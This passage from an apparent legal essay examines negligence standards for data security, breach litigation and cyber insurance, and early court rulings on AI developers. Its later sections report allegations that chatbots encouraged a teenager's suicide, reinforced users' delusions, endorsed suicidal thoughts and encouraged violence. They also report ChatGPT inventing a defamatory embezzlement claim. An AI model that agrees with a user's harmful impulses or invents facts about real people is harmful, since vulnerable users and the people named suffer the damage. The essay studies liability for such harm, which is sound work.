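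California allows consumers to claim $100 to $750 each for some data breaches caused by a lack of reasonable security, even if they suffered no injury, according to JD Supra's *Sedona Conference Proposes Legal Test*. Claims by 100,000 people would total $10 million to $75 million. It is unclear whether a court applying the Sedona Conference's proposed test would treat such sums as a measure of harm.

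The formula is most convincing when a precaution is cheap. In one of the Sedona Conference's invented cases, a startup with 22 employees holds mortgage records on about 20 million people. A security test finds a flaw in its software, and the company schedules the repair for six months later because it thinks the flaw is hard to exploit. A hacker breaks in before the repair and publishes the data. Repairing the flaw immediately would have cost an extra $5,000. The plaintiff's expert estimates that an immediate repair would have cut the chance of a harmful breach during the delay from 12.2% to 1.7%, and that such a breach would cost consumers $740,000. The repair would have prevented $77,700 of expected harm, so the delay was unreasonable.

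The estimate of harm comes to less than four cents for each person in the database, and the two sides in a real case would dispute it. But if the probabilities are about right, the conclusion would change only if the total harm were below about $48,000. The conclusion is much more sensitive to the estimate for the company with the $300,000 control. An expert who put the harm at $14 million and another who put it at $16 million would disagree about whether that company had been careless.

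Under the Sedona test, the written rules still matter because they show industry custom. If a plaintiff proves that the industry generally uses a control and the defendant did not, the defendant has to justify the omission, for example by showing that another method worked as well or that the control cost more than it was worth. A company can also offer evidence that it followed custom, but that evidence carries less weight. Under negligence per se, a company is presumed careless if it broke a law that required a specific control, but not if it ignored official guidance that lacks the force of law, such as the FTC's guidebook.

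A plaintiff without this kind of evidence can lose outright. In *Silverpop Systems v. Leading Market Technologies* (2016), the Eleventh Circuit rejected a customer's negligence claim against a service provider that had suffered a data breach, because the customer had not identified any standards that companies in that industry ordinarily followed.

Some plaintiffs have tried to use the FTC's statute as the standard through negligence per se. Federal trial judges in northern Georgia allowed this in suits against Equifax and the restaurant chain Arby's, but the Eighth Circuit refused in 2019 because Congress had left enforcement to the FTC alone. The Georgia approach is somewhat circular, because Tjoflat concluded in *LabMD* that the FTC had taken its own standard from the law of negligence. A jury that used the statute to define reasonable care would be referred back to the reasonable care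 standard in negligence law.

### Safe harbors

Ohio was the first state to reward companies for following the written rules. Under its 2018 statute, a company that loses data has a defense to negligence and other tort claims if it had a written security program that "reasonably conforms" to a recognized framework. The list includes the NIST framework, the CIS Controls, the federal health-care security rule and the payment card standard. The program must suit the company's size, activities and resources, the sensitivity of its data, and the cost of security tools. Companies have a year to conform to a revised framework, so the legal standard can change without a new law.

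Several states have followed, with different rewards:

| Statute | What the company must do | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio (2018) and Iowa (2023) | Keep a written program that reasonably conforms to a listed framework | A defense to tort claims over a data breach |
| Utah (2021) | Keep a similar program and act in reasonable time on threats it knows about | A defense to claims that its security was inadequate |
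| Connecticut (2021) | Keep a program that conforms to a listed framework | No punitive damages, unless it was grossly negligent or acted willfully |
| Texas (2025) | Have fewer than 250 employees and take measures that increase with size, from password rules and staff training to a full framework | No punitive damages |

Punitive damages are rare in negligence suits, so the protection in Connecticut and Texas is much narrower than Ohio's. In 2024, Tennessee barred class actions over cybersecurity incidents unless the company was grossly negligent or acted willfully. Companies do not have to follow any framework to get this protection, so the law gives them no guidance on what care requires. Florida's governor vetoed a safe-harbor bill the same year, arguing that it would encourage companies to do the minimum.

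McGeveran doubts that Ohio's defense adds much, because a company that followed a good framework would argue that it had been reasonable anyway. He is right about the substance, but the statute requires a jury that finds reasonable conformity to accept the defense, whereas a jury in an ordinary negligence case may decide that following the framework was not enough.

The company still has to prove that it conformed, which usually takes evidence, so the defense will seldom end a suit at the motion to dismiss. The Sedona Conference also points out that Ohio did not rank its factors. A small clinic with very sensitive records and little money cannot tell from the statute whether adopting half of a framework would protect it. A jury would then have to decide whether the clinic's program "reasonably" conformed, which is close to the question the safe harbor was supposed to replace.

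### Twenty years of standards

| Year | Development |
|---|---|
| 2002 | California passes the first data-breach notification law, in force from 2003. The FTC settles its first cases over broken security promises. |
| 2003 | Federal regulators issue the final security rule for health care. Financial companies already have theirs. |
| 2004 | Card companies publish a common security standard. |
| 2005 | The FTC begins its series of cases over weak security. |
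| 2007 | The FTC publishes a security guidebook for businesses. Minnesota puts part of the card standard into law. |
| 2008 | The first version of the CIS Controls appears. |
| 2010 | Massachusetts requires written security programs. |
| 2014 | NIST publishes its Cybersecurity Framework. |
| 2015 | The Third Circuit rules against Wyndham on fair notice. |
| 2016 | California's attorney general treats the CIS Controls as the minimum for reasonable security. |
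| 2017 | New York issues security rules for financial companies. |
| 2018 | The last states pass notification laws. Ohio creates its safe harbor, the Eleventh Circuit strikes down the LabMD order, and Pennsylvania's supreme court recognizes a duty to protect data in *Dittman*. |
| 2021 | The Sedona Conference publishes the final version of its test. |
| 2022 | Congress passes the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. |

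Once a final regulation is in force, the 2022 act will require companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report serious incidents to the government within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The act does not set a general security standard, but the reports could help develop one by providing reliable figures on the risk of loss. McGeveran notes that insurers have lacked such figures, and the Sedona test depends on them.

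Different kinds of companies got a usable security standard at different times. Hospitals, banks and shops that took cards had detailed rules by about 2004. Other companies had the FTC's guidebook in 2007 and the CIS Controls a year later, which were enough to identify gross failures like those alleged against Wyndham. The best single date for companies in general is 2014, when NIST published a framework that industry had helped to write and that regulators soon cited. That was twelve years after California passed its notification law, and it took another four years for a state to give companies a defense in court for following the framework.

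In 2015, when the trial judge in the UPMC case found no generally accepted standard of care, companies already had several widely used lists of precautions, and a court could have compared UPMC's alleged omissions with any of them. But they had no agreed way to decide how much of each list a particular company needed. The Sedona Conference proposed one six years later, though it does not bind courts.

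## Did the lawsuits make companies more secure?

Companies had usable guidance on protecting personal data by 2014 at the latest, but lawsuits could still have given them a stronger reason to follow it. Solove and Hartzog concluded in *Breached!* (2022) that litigation had added to the cost of data breaches and accomplished little else. A lawsuit improves security only if it costs the company a significant amount, better security lowers that cost, and managers respond. Researchers know more about what lawsuits cost than about whether better security lowers that cost, and they know least about how managers respond.

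### What the suits cost

Equifax agreed to the best-known settlement after hackers took the data of about 147 million people in 2017. According to Edgeworth Economics, the settlement created a fund of $380.5 million, or about $2.60 a person. Equifax promised up to $125 million more if needed to cover claims for certain out-of-pocket losses, but even the full $505.5 million would come to only $3.44 a person.

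Many other settlements have no fixed total, and the company promises to pay each class member who files a valid claim, up to a limit. Nebraska Medicine, a hospital system, agreed in 2021 to pay up to $300 a person, or up to $3,000 for extraordinary losses, and $20 an hour for up to six hours spent dealing with the data breach. If 2% of a class of 100,000 people claimed the full six hours and nothing else, such a settlement would cost $240,000 plus legal fees.

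In 2015 the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, estimated that the average company spent $1.07 million on legal costs after a data breach, more than it spent on detecting and investigating the breach ($990,000) or notifying people ($170,000). *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites these figures to explain why companies wanted insurance against lawsuits.

Lawsuits have probably become a smaller part of the total since then. Ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays, can shut down the business. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, cite insurance claims data showing that this interruption costs more than litigation. Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, report that the median loss from a cyber incident rose from $190,000 to almost $3 million over 15 years.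 The costliest tenth of incidents in 2024 averaged more than $28 million.

A company might also lose customers after a data breach, which would punish it without any lawsuit. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) looked for this effect at Home Depot, a hardware chain from which criminals stole 56 million card numbers in 2014. Customers could switch most easily if they lived near a Lowe's, the chain's main competitor, so the study compared 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's within three miles with 114 that did not, over 20 weeks. It found no sign that the stores near a Lowe's lost business.

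Their estimate for sales is too imprecise to rule out a 15% drop, but their estimate for store visits makes a drop of more than 5% unlikely. The comparison would also miss any loss that affected all the stores equally. Home Depot seems not to have expected such a loss. When it warned investors about the breach that September, it listed the costs of liability, litigation and repairs, but not lost sales. If customers rarely leave after a breach, companies have less reason to invest in security unless lawsuits or regulators give them one.

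### Whether careless companies paid more

Settlements seldom depend directly on how careless the company was, because the parties usually settle before a judge or jury considers this. *When Is a Cyber Incident Likely to Be Litigated* (Kesan and Zhang, 2021) found that characteristics of the company and the incident help determine both the odds of a suit and the cost of settling it. Outsiders can observe those characteristics more easily than the company's level of care, which they can seldom judge before discovery.

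A careful company can therefore pay as much as a careless one after a similar data breach. Companies still have an incentive to take care, because a company that halves its chance of a breach also halves its expected bill from lawsuits, whether or not a court would have called it careless. Strict liability relies on the same effect. Miller (2024) notes in *Navigating Data Security Challenges* that Solove and Hartzog compare the cost of notification letters to a strict liability fine, since a company has to send them even if it was not at fault.

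However, lawsuits encourage a company to spend on security only to the extent that they add to its own losses. The control in the earlier example costs $300,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $20 million data breach from 3% to 1%. Suppose that $3 million of the loss falls on the company even if nobody sues, and that lawsuits add the $1.07 million in legal costs from the Ponemon estimate. The control would then save the company about $81,000 a year on average, much less than it costs.

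| What the company pays for | Cost of a data breach to the company | Yearly saving from the control | Does the control pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own losses | $3 million | $60,000 | No |
| Its own losses and the legal costs | $4.07 million | $81,400 | No |
| Everyone's losses | $20 million | $400,000 | Yes |

The lawsuits add only $21,400 a year to the value of the control. Omitting the control is negligent under the Hand formula, but the lawsuits would have to cost the company $12 million before the control paid for itself.

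Most data breaches have not led to a class action. According to a 2019 law-firm report cited by Miller, 4% to 6% of publicly reported breaches did, and plaintiffs' lawyers concentrated on the largest. The share may be higher now, because filings have multiplied since 2018. Miller concludes that neither lawsuits nor the FTC gives companies enough reason to take stricter precautions, and suggests that legislators make companies strictly liable for data breaches.

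Companies could also reduce the cost of lawsuits without preventing data breaches. In the 2014 study of federal cases, companies that offered free credit monitoring had much lower odds of being sued, but credit monitoring doesn't keep hackers out. Companies could also buy insurance and control what plaintiffs learned about the breach.

### What insurers asked for

In the early 2000s, class actions were often the largest direct cost of a data breach, and insurers began selling policies that covered legal fees and settlements. A company with such a policy has less to fear from a suit, but it still has a financial reason to improve its security if the insurer charges well-protected companies less or refuses to cover poorly protected ones.

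In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security held a roundtable on how to expand the cyber-insurance market. Schwarcz and Wolff describe the hope that companies might adopt security controls to get cyber insurance, as people install smoke detectors and sprinklers to get fire insurance. Insurers would learn from their claims which controls worked and offer discounts for them. They could also revise their requirements every year when policies renewed, whereas a regulator might take years to write a rule.

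The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff find that it did little to strengthen security. Most insurers sent customers long questionnaires instead of inspecting their systems. They asked, for example, whether a company encrypted its data, and a company that encrypted it badly could still truthfully answer yes. Because insurers could not measure security well, most based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that spent more on security could expect to pay about the same premium.

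Insurers also misjudged the risk. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) report in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that an unexpected surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums. Until then insurers had relied on past claims, which were a poor guide because criminals kept changing their methods. Companies rarely had to report incidents other than the theft of personal data, so insurers knew little about attacks on companies they did not cover.

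Pain and Romanosky describe a more direct test, based on policies that one of the largest insurance brokers sold between 2019 and 2022. Outside firms had scored companies' security by scanning their systems from the internet. Such scores have some power to predict incidents, but they had no meaningful effect on premiums. Insurers relied more on companies' assessments of their own security when deciding whom to cover, and they limited their losses mainly by capping payouts. Pain works for the Geneva Association, whose members are insurance executives, so he has no obvious motive to understate insurers' influence.

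Insurers may have had more effect through the conditions they set than through their prices. The usual example is requiring multi-factor authentication, which means a second proof of identity besides a password. Mott, Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Between a rock and a hard(ening) place*, spoke to 96 professionals, mainly in the UK, from insurance, security, law enforcement and related fields. They found that ransomware losses had made insurers stricter, and that the new requirements might be pushing buyers to adopt multi-factor authentication and more secure backups sooner. Some organizations could no longer get affordable cover.

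This would matter because multi-factor authentication works. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied commercial Microsoft accounts that had shown suspicious activity and found that it greatly improved protection. Text messages helped, although a dedicated app did better. The researchers work for Microsoft, which makes such an app. Pain and Romanosky also cite the Identity Theft Resource Center, a nonprofit, which counted six data breaches in 2024 that each affected at least 100 million people and judged that multi-factor authentication could have prevented four of them.

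Insurers' contribution to the control's spread is harder to measure. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) credits them with making it standard but offers no data. In a 2024 survey by Sophos, which sells security products, 76% of companies said they had invested more in security in order to apply for insurance, but spending more does not necessarily make a company safer. RUSI's *No evidence organizations with cyberinsurance more likely to pay ransom* (2023), which summarizes research by the British defense think tank, more cautiously describes growing evidence that insurance raises minimum standards, particularly among smaller companies.

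The findings on prices and conditions are compatible, because an insurer that demands multi-factor authentication can bring weak companies up to a minimum, while flat premiums give companies that already meet it no reason to go further. Enforcing the minimum also depends on what customers report about their own security. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' controls.

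Lawsuits are only partly responsible for these conditions. They created much of the early demand for cyber insurance, but insurers tightened their requirements after paying for ransomware attacks, in which lost business costs more than litigation. Insurers would have had reason to require multi-factor authentication even from a company that had no customer data and faced no risk of a class action.

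### Investigations run by lawyers

After a data breach, a company often hires a forensic firm to find out how the intruders got in and what they took. The firm's report may be a plaintiff's best evidence that the company was careless, but two legal protections can keep it out of the case. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, including those with experts who help the lawyer give it. Work-product protection covers documents that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. Companies therefore often have a law firm hire and direct the investigators. CrowdStrike, a security company, reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

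The bank Capital One had outside lawyers direct the forensic work after a 2019 breach exposed the data of 100 million customers. It had signed a contract with the forensic firm Mandiant in 2015 so that it could respond quickly to an attack. In July 2019 it hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. Four days later, the three firms signed a letter under which Mandiant would provide the same services on the same payment terms, but under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant sent its report to the lawyers in September. Copies later went to the bank's board, its regulators, its auditor and dozens of its employees.

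Customers who had sued Capital One asked for the report, and a magistrate judge ordered the bank to produce it. A federal district judge in eastern Virginia upheld the order in June 2020 in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*. Everyone accepted that litigation was likely when Mandiant started work, but Capital One also had to show that Mandiant would not have written essentially the same report without the prospect of a lawsuit. The bank could not show this because the old contract and the new letter covered identical services.

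The ruling helped these plaintiffs, but it gave other companies a reason to avoid creating such a report. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with cyberattacks, and found that the ruling had made lawyers more aggressive about secrecy. Lawyers chose forensic firms that had never worked for the client, even though those firms knew less about its network, and they let fewer employees see the findings. They often told investigators not to recommend improvements, and increasingly asked for no final report, especially when the findings suggested that the client's security had been poor.

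These habits can leave the people repairing a system without a full account of what went wrong. One investigator described working under a company's lawyer who specialized in real estate and knew nothing about the payment card standard. Lawyers also routinely refuse to share written findings with insurers and regulators. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that insurers often supply the lawyers, and that some of these lawyers do not want anyone to record which safeguards were in place. As a result, insurers lack the information they need to learn which controls work and to charge lower premiums to companies that use them.

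The interviews show how secrecy could weaken security, but not how many later attacks it allowed. Schwarcz and colleagues found only limited evidence that fear of disclosure affected what companies did before a data breach. Lawsuits are not the only reason for secrecy, since companies also want to avoid regulators' attention and bad publicity. The researchers propose protecting an investigation's findings whether or not a lawyer directs it, while requiring companies to disclose specific forensic evidence about the attack. Plaintiffs would still get facts about a company's security, and the company's engineers could write down what needed fixing.

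### What researchers have measured

Researchers have measured the effects of breach notification laws more often than those of lawsuits. States passed these laws at different times, so researchers can compare states that had one with states that did not yet have one. The laws also matter for lawsuits, because people cannot sue over a breach they have not heard about.

The most often cited result comes from *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), which used reports to the FTC and found that disclosure laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6%. An earlier draft had found no statistically significant effect, according to iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?*.

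Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, studied the full period in which states adopted breach notification laws. They found no decrease in the number or size of breaches, and no decrease in the misuse of data over the longer term. Because their estimates were precise, they do not attribute these findings to a lack of data. The result held across different kinds of companies and laws, including laws that let victims sue. They suggest that the laws may have failed because notification standards differed between states and too little information reached the public.

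Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, estimated the effects of individual provisions in these laws. He compared identity-theft reports in each state that adopted a provision with those in a weighted mix of other states, a method known as synthetic control. Provisions letting people sue had only a small effect. Requiring companies to notify state regulators cut reports by about 10%, while laws that made companies report even low-risk data breaches were followed by a 4% increase. Notifying regulators may have had more effect than letting people sue because a regulator can investigate a company before anyone has proved a loss. The 10% result is hard to reconcile with Vaaler and Greenwood's finding, and neither study is conclusive.

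Kesari's result on private suits comes closest to directly measuring the effect of litigation, but it does not measure the effect of negligence suits. A right to sue under a notification law usually concerns a company's failure to give proper notice. People could often sue for negligence whether or not the notification law mentioned lawsuits, so the comparison leaves out most of the litigation. National companies also tend to adopt one security program for all their customers, so if a strict law in one state improved security everywhere, a comparison between states would miss much of the benefit.

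There is even less evidence on safe harbors, which are supposed to reward good security directly. Risk & Insurance's *Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Laws Expand Across Six States, Offering Legal Protection* (2025) describes the protection companies can get but gives no figures on whether companies in those states became more secure.

The overall trend in breaches doesn't show whether the lawsuits made companies more secure either. Edgeworth Economics counts 447 data breaches exposing personal information in 2012 and 1,802 in 2022, and lawsuits also multiplied over that period. Attackers were improving and companies were collecting more data, so the number of breaches might have risen further without the lawsuits.

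The strongest evidence against Solove and Hartzog's verdict is Equifax's commitment, as part of its settlement, to spend $1 billion on data security and related technology. That is nearly twice the most it could owe to the victims' fund. Equifax would probably have spent some of that money on security anyway, since it had suffered a public disaster and was negotiating with federal and state regulators at the same time. The commitment also came after the hackers had the data. Still, the settlement required Equifax to spend money on security, which does more than add to the company's costs.

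Solove and Hartzog are right that suits added cost, and the studies of notification laws give little reason to think that those laws, or the right to sue under them, greatly improved security. It is still uncertain whether negligence suits accomplished "little else." Pennsylvania and Georgia might offer a better test, because their supreme courts reached opposite conclusions about the duty to protect data six months apart. A researcher could compare the security of small local employers in the two states before and after those rulings. Large companies would be less useful to study because they can be sued in many states, so they would have reason to protect their data in both.

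## What have courts decided so far about negligent AI developers?

The two best-known rulings on whether an AI developer was negligent came within days of each other in May 2025. In Florida, a federal judge let the mother of a teenager who had died proceed with most of her claims against a chatbot company. In Georgia, a state judge ended a radio host's suit against OpenAI. Neither case reached a jury. Later suits against OpenAI over suicides and killings have so far produced mainly procedural rulings.

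### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character Technologies runs Character A.I., an app where people talk with chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities and other roles. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had earlier developed a chatbot called LaMDA at Google. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarized the plaintiff's account of the company's origins in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a ruling on a motion to dismiss. In that account, Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and some employees warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words; the two engineers left that November and launched Character A.I. about a year later.

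Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mainly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations became sexual. Within a few months he had withdrawn from his family and quit his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. His parents took his phone away in February 2024. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few messages with the character he had fallen in love with, and killed himself. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. On its page *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group that helped bring the suit, describes it as the first wrongful-death case against an AI chatbot company.

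The defendants argued that they owed Setzer no duty. Florida courts ordinarily impose a duty to prevent self-harm only on someone who has taken custody of the person, as a hospital does with a patient. Garcia conceded that the company never had custody of her son. She argued that its control over the app was enough, but Conway noted that Garcia cited no authority for this.

Conway found a duty under a broader rule, which the Florida Supreme Court set out in 1992. A duty arises whenever someone's activity "creates a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and that person can control the risk. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the dangers, partly because of the warnings inside Google. Conway held that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they could control, so they had to reduce it or take sufficient precautions. Pennsylvania's supreme court had reasoned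 similarly in *Dittman*, the case about UPMC's employees.

Conway did not have to decide what precautions would have been sufficient, and other developers cannot learn from the ruling whether an age check, a warning or different training would have met the duty. The threshold at this stage was low. Conway also let Garcia proceed with a claim of negligence per se under a Florida statute against simulating sexual activity online with a child under 16, although neither side had explained whether text messages could count as simulation. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because the company had made no physical contact with Setzer and had not directed its conduct at his mother.

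Conway also kept Google in the case. Garcia had alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. If so, Google could be liable as a component manufacturer. The law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, worries that this could make any company that supplies a model strictly liable for what other firms build with it. That reads the ruling broadly, since a developer that only sells access to its model does much less than Garcia alleged Google did.

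Goldman makes a stronger point about the evidence. Conway inferred from Google's refusal to release LaMDA in 2021 that Google knew the app was defective, but Google or Character Technologies might have fixed the problem afterwards. A judge cannot consider evidence of a fix until summary judgment. The inference could also discourage developers from recording their doubts about a model, much as the *Capital One* ruling discouraged companies from commissioning frank reports on data breaches.

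### The speech defense

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred all of Garcia's claims. If courts accept this argument, it could end AI cases before anyone examines the company's care, as standing did in data-breach cases.

Conway let Character Technologies invoke its users' right to receive speech, comparing it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to defend its customers' rights. The company still had to show that a chatbot's output is speech. It compared chatbots to video games and social media, which the Supreme Court has protected. The Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. Conway thought the company had not explained how a chatbot resembles video games or social media.

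Conway also cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person makes any expressive choice when a platform lets a large language model decide which posts to remove. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

Goldman calls the doubt plainly wrong, since words strung together are speech by definition and the only real question is whose speech they are. The free-speech group FIRE objects on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, that the First Amendment has blocked similar claims against other media for decades. These are serious criticisms, and Conway left herself room to change her mind after hearing more. Defendants have no automatic right to appeal when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case. The parties settled before the case set a binding precedent, and the company, which announced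 its bankruptcy in October 2026, never had to defend its precautions before a jury.

### Is an AI model a product?

Garcia brought product liability claims as well as negligence claims. Strict product liability depends on whether a product was defective, not on how careful the company was. It applies only to products, and the defendants argued that Character A.I. was a service.

Florida courts follow a widely used summary of tort law that lists a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products but does not define the term. Most courts hold that ideas, words and images are not products. In one case a mother claimed that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and the judge rejected the product claim because the alleged harm came from the game's ideas. Judges disagree more about apps. In 2022 a Florida judge ruled that the ride-hailing app Lyft was a product, in a suit by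 someone whom a Lyft driver had hit. The plaintiff claimed that the app had distracted the driver and did not object to any idea expressed in it. In 2023 a California state judge considered Facebook closer to a service, while a federal judge in the same state let product claims proceed over particular features of social media platforms.

Conway drew the same line. She held that Character A.I. was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, and not from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had alleged several such defects:

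- The app did not confirm users' ages.
- It lacked reporting mechanisms.
- Users could not exclude indecent content.
- The company had programmed the characters to imitate human mannerisms.

The conversations may have done the harm, Conway reasoned, but these design choices had made them possible.

Goldman thinks the line is illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He also thinks that design is a form of expression and that the First Amendment prevents courts from requiring age checks.

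His first objection applies to some alleged defects more than others. Engineers can add an age check without changing what the chatbot says. But a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user comes from training and appears only in what it writes, so a plaintiff can call it a design defect and the developer can call it expression. Claims about this tendency are central to the suits against OpenAI. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts.

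Conway ruled on an app, so she did not settle whether a model on its own is a product. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability standards to AI systems (National Law Review, *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*, 2026).

### Walters v. OpenAI

The Georgia case got further than Garcia's, reaching summary judgment, which the developer won. A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The summary included a false claim that the suit accused Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl was suspicious and confirmed within 90 minutes that the accusation was made up. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

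Judge Cason ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025, on three grounds. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the opinion at length. Cason first held that ChatGPT's answer was not defamatory, because a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up, he had seen OpenAI's warnings, and the version he was using had no information as recent as the lawsuit. Another ground was that Walters had suffered no damages, as he admitted under oath.

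The remaining ground was that Walters had not shown a lack of reasonable care. Negligence in defamation law depends on the skill and care a reasonable publisher would normally use, which is closer to the professional standard for doctors than to the ordinary negligence standard. Cason found that Walters had "identified no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position" would have followed, and no evidence that OpenAI had fallen short of them. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to avoid such errors were "industry-leading", and Walters offered no expert to contradict him. The Eleventh Circuit had rejected the data-breach claim in *Silverpop* for a similar reason.

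Walters's lawyer instead made a general argument, telling the court that a prudent man would not "unleash a system on the public that makes up random false statements", as the ABA Journal reported. Cason answered that publishers are not negligent merely because they know they can make mistakes. She considered Walters's rule strict liability in effect, because it would bar a developer from running a large language model at all, "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors".

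The Hand formula leads to a similar answer. Walters proposed only one precaution, keeping ChatGPT off the market, and its burden would be the loss of everything users gain from the product. A plaintiff who proposes a smaller precaution has a better chance. For example, an expert might have testified that a cheap technique would have made ChatGPT decline to summarize documents it could not read.

As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice". According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), this required clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI knew the statement was false or probably false. He could not meet that standard after failing to show ordinary negligence.

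Goldman warns against reading much into a case this weak, and a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts. But he sees a lasting problem with measuring OpenAI against its industry. A company that leads the market largely sets the custom, so it will usually meet that standard, while smaller rivals may not. Under the ordinary negligence standard, a court could still find that the whole industry's practice falls short of reasonable care, as Hand said in *The T. J. Hooper*, but someone would first have to present evidence of a better practice.

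The Florida and Georgia rulings are compatible. Conway held that a company that releases a chatbot with known risks has a duty to take care, and Cason held that releasing one with known flaws does not by itself breach the standard of care. A plaintiff may therefore survive a motion to dismiss by alleging that the developer knew the danger, but lose at summary judgment without evidence of a specific precaution a reasonable developer would have taken. Och (2026), a defense lawyer, expects courts to draw that evidence from industry practice, voluntary frameworks, expert testimony and companies' internal policies. In *Negligence & AI* she warns that plaintiffs may treat a company's public promises about safety as the standard it failed to meet.

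### The suits over deaths

Adam Raine, a teenager from Orange County, California, died by suicide, and his family blames ChatGPT. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, reports that the plaintiffs claim ChatGPT was a defective product, less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. In early 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate the Raine suit with similar suits so that one judge could handle their shared evidence and legal questions. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 cases and reports that Murphy paused them until the court assigned a trial judge. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13.

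The group is still growing. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe four more private suits, filed in San Francisco in October, that lawyers expect to join it. Late in the year, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) described families who did not yet know whether the law could hold the company responsible. As far as public reports show, by early December no judge in the coordinated cases had set a trial date or ruled on duty, causation, or whether a suicide breaks the causal chain between the chatbot and the death. The California court does not have to follow Conway's ruling, which applied Florida law.

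Three other suits have produced orders or motions but no ruling on fault:

- **The Adams killing.** Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after conversations in which, his family says, ChatGPT encouraged his delusions. Adams's estate is part of the coordinated cases. Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court, where a judge refused in April 2026 to halt the suit, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.
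- **The stalking suit.** A woman said that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and to give her lawyers his chat logs, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports. This was an interim order.
- **The Florida State University shooting.** A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the judge applies the Florida rule that Conway used, the dispute will be over whether OpenAI created a foreseeable risk that it could control.

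State governments have sued too, but mostly on other grounds. Eight attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, four months after Florida did. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, for allegedly promising safety that its products lacked. A court could decide that claim by comparing OpenAI's statements with the facts, without defining reasonable care. Many of the claims resemble those that states brought against Meta over teenagers' social media use, which Meta settled in August. California's suit, filed in November, concerns the Hugging Face break-in.

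### Proving harm and causation after a death

Families suing over a death do not face the obstacle that stopped many data-breach suits. They have suffered a concrete injury that satisfies the standing requirement, and the economic loss rule does not apply to bodily harm. One family's claim can also be large enough to bring alone, without the class certification that the Chili's customers needed. Some of the coordinated plaintiffs are living users who allege psychological harm, and they may face more of the skepticism that judges have shown toward anxiety over stolen data.

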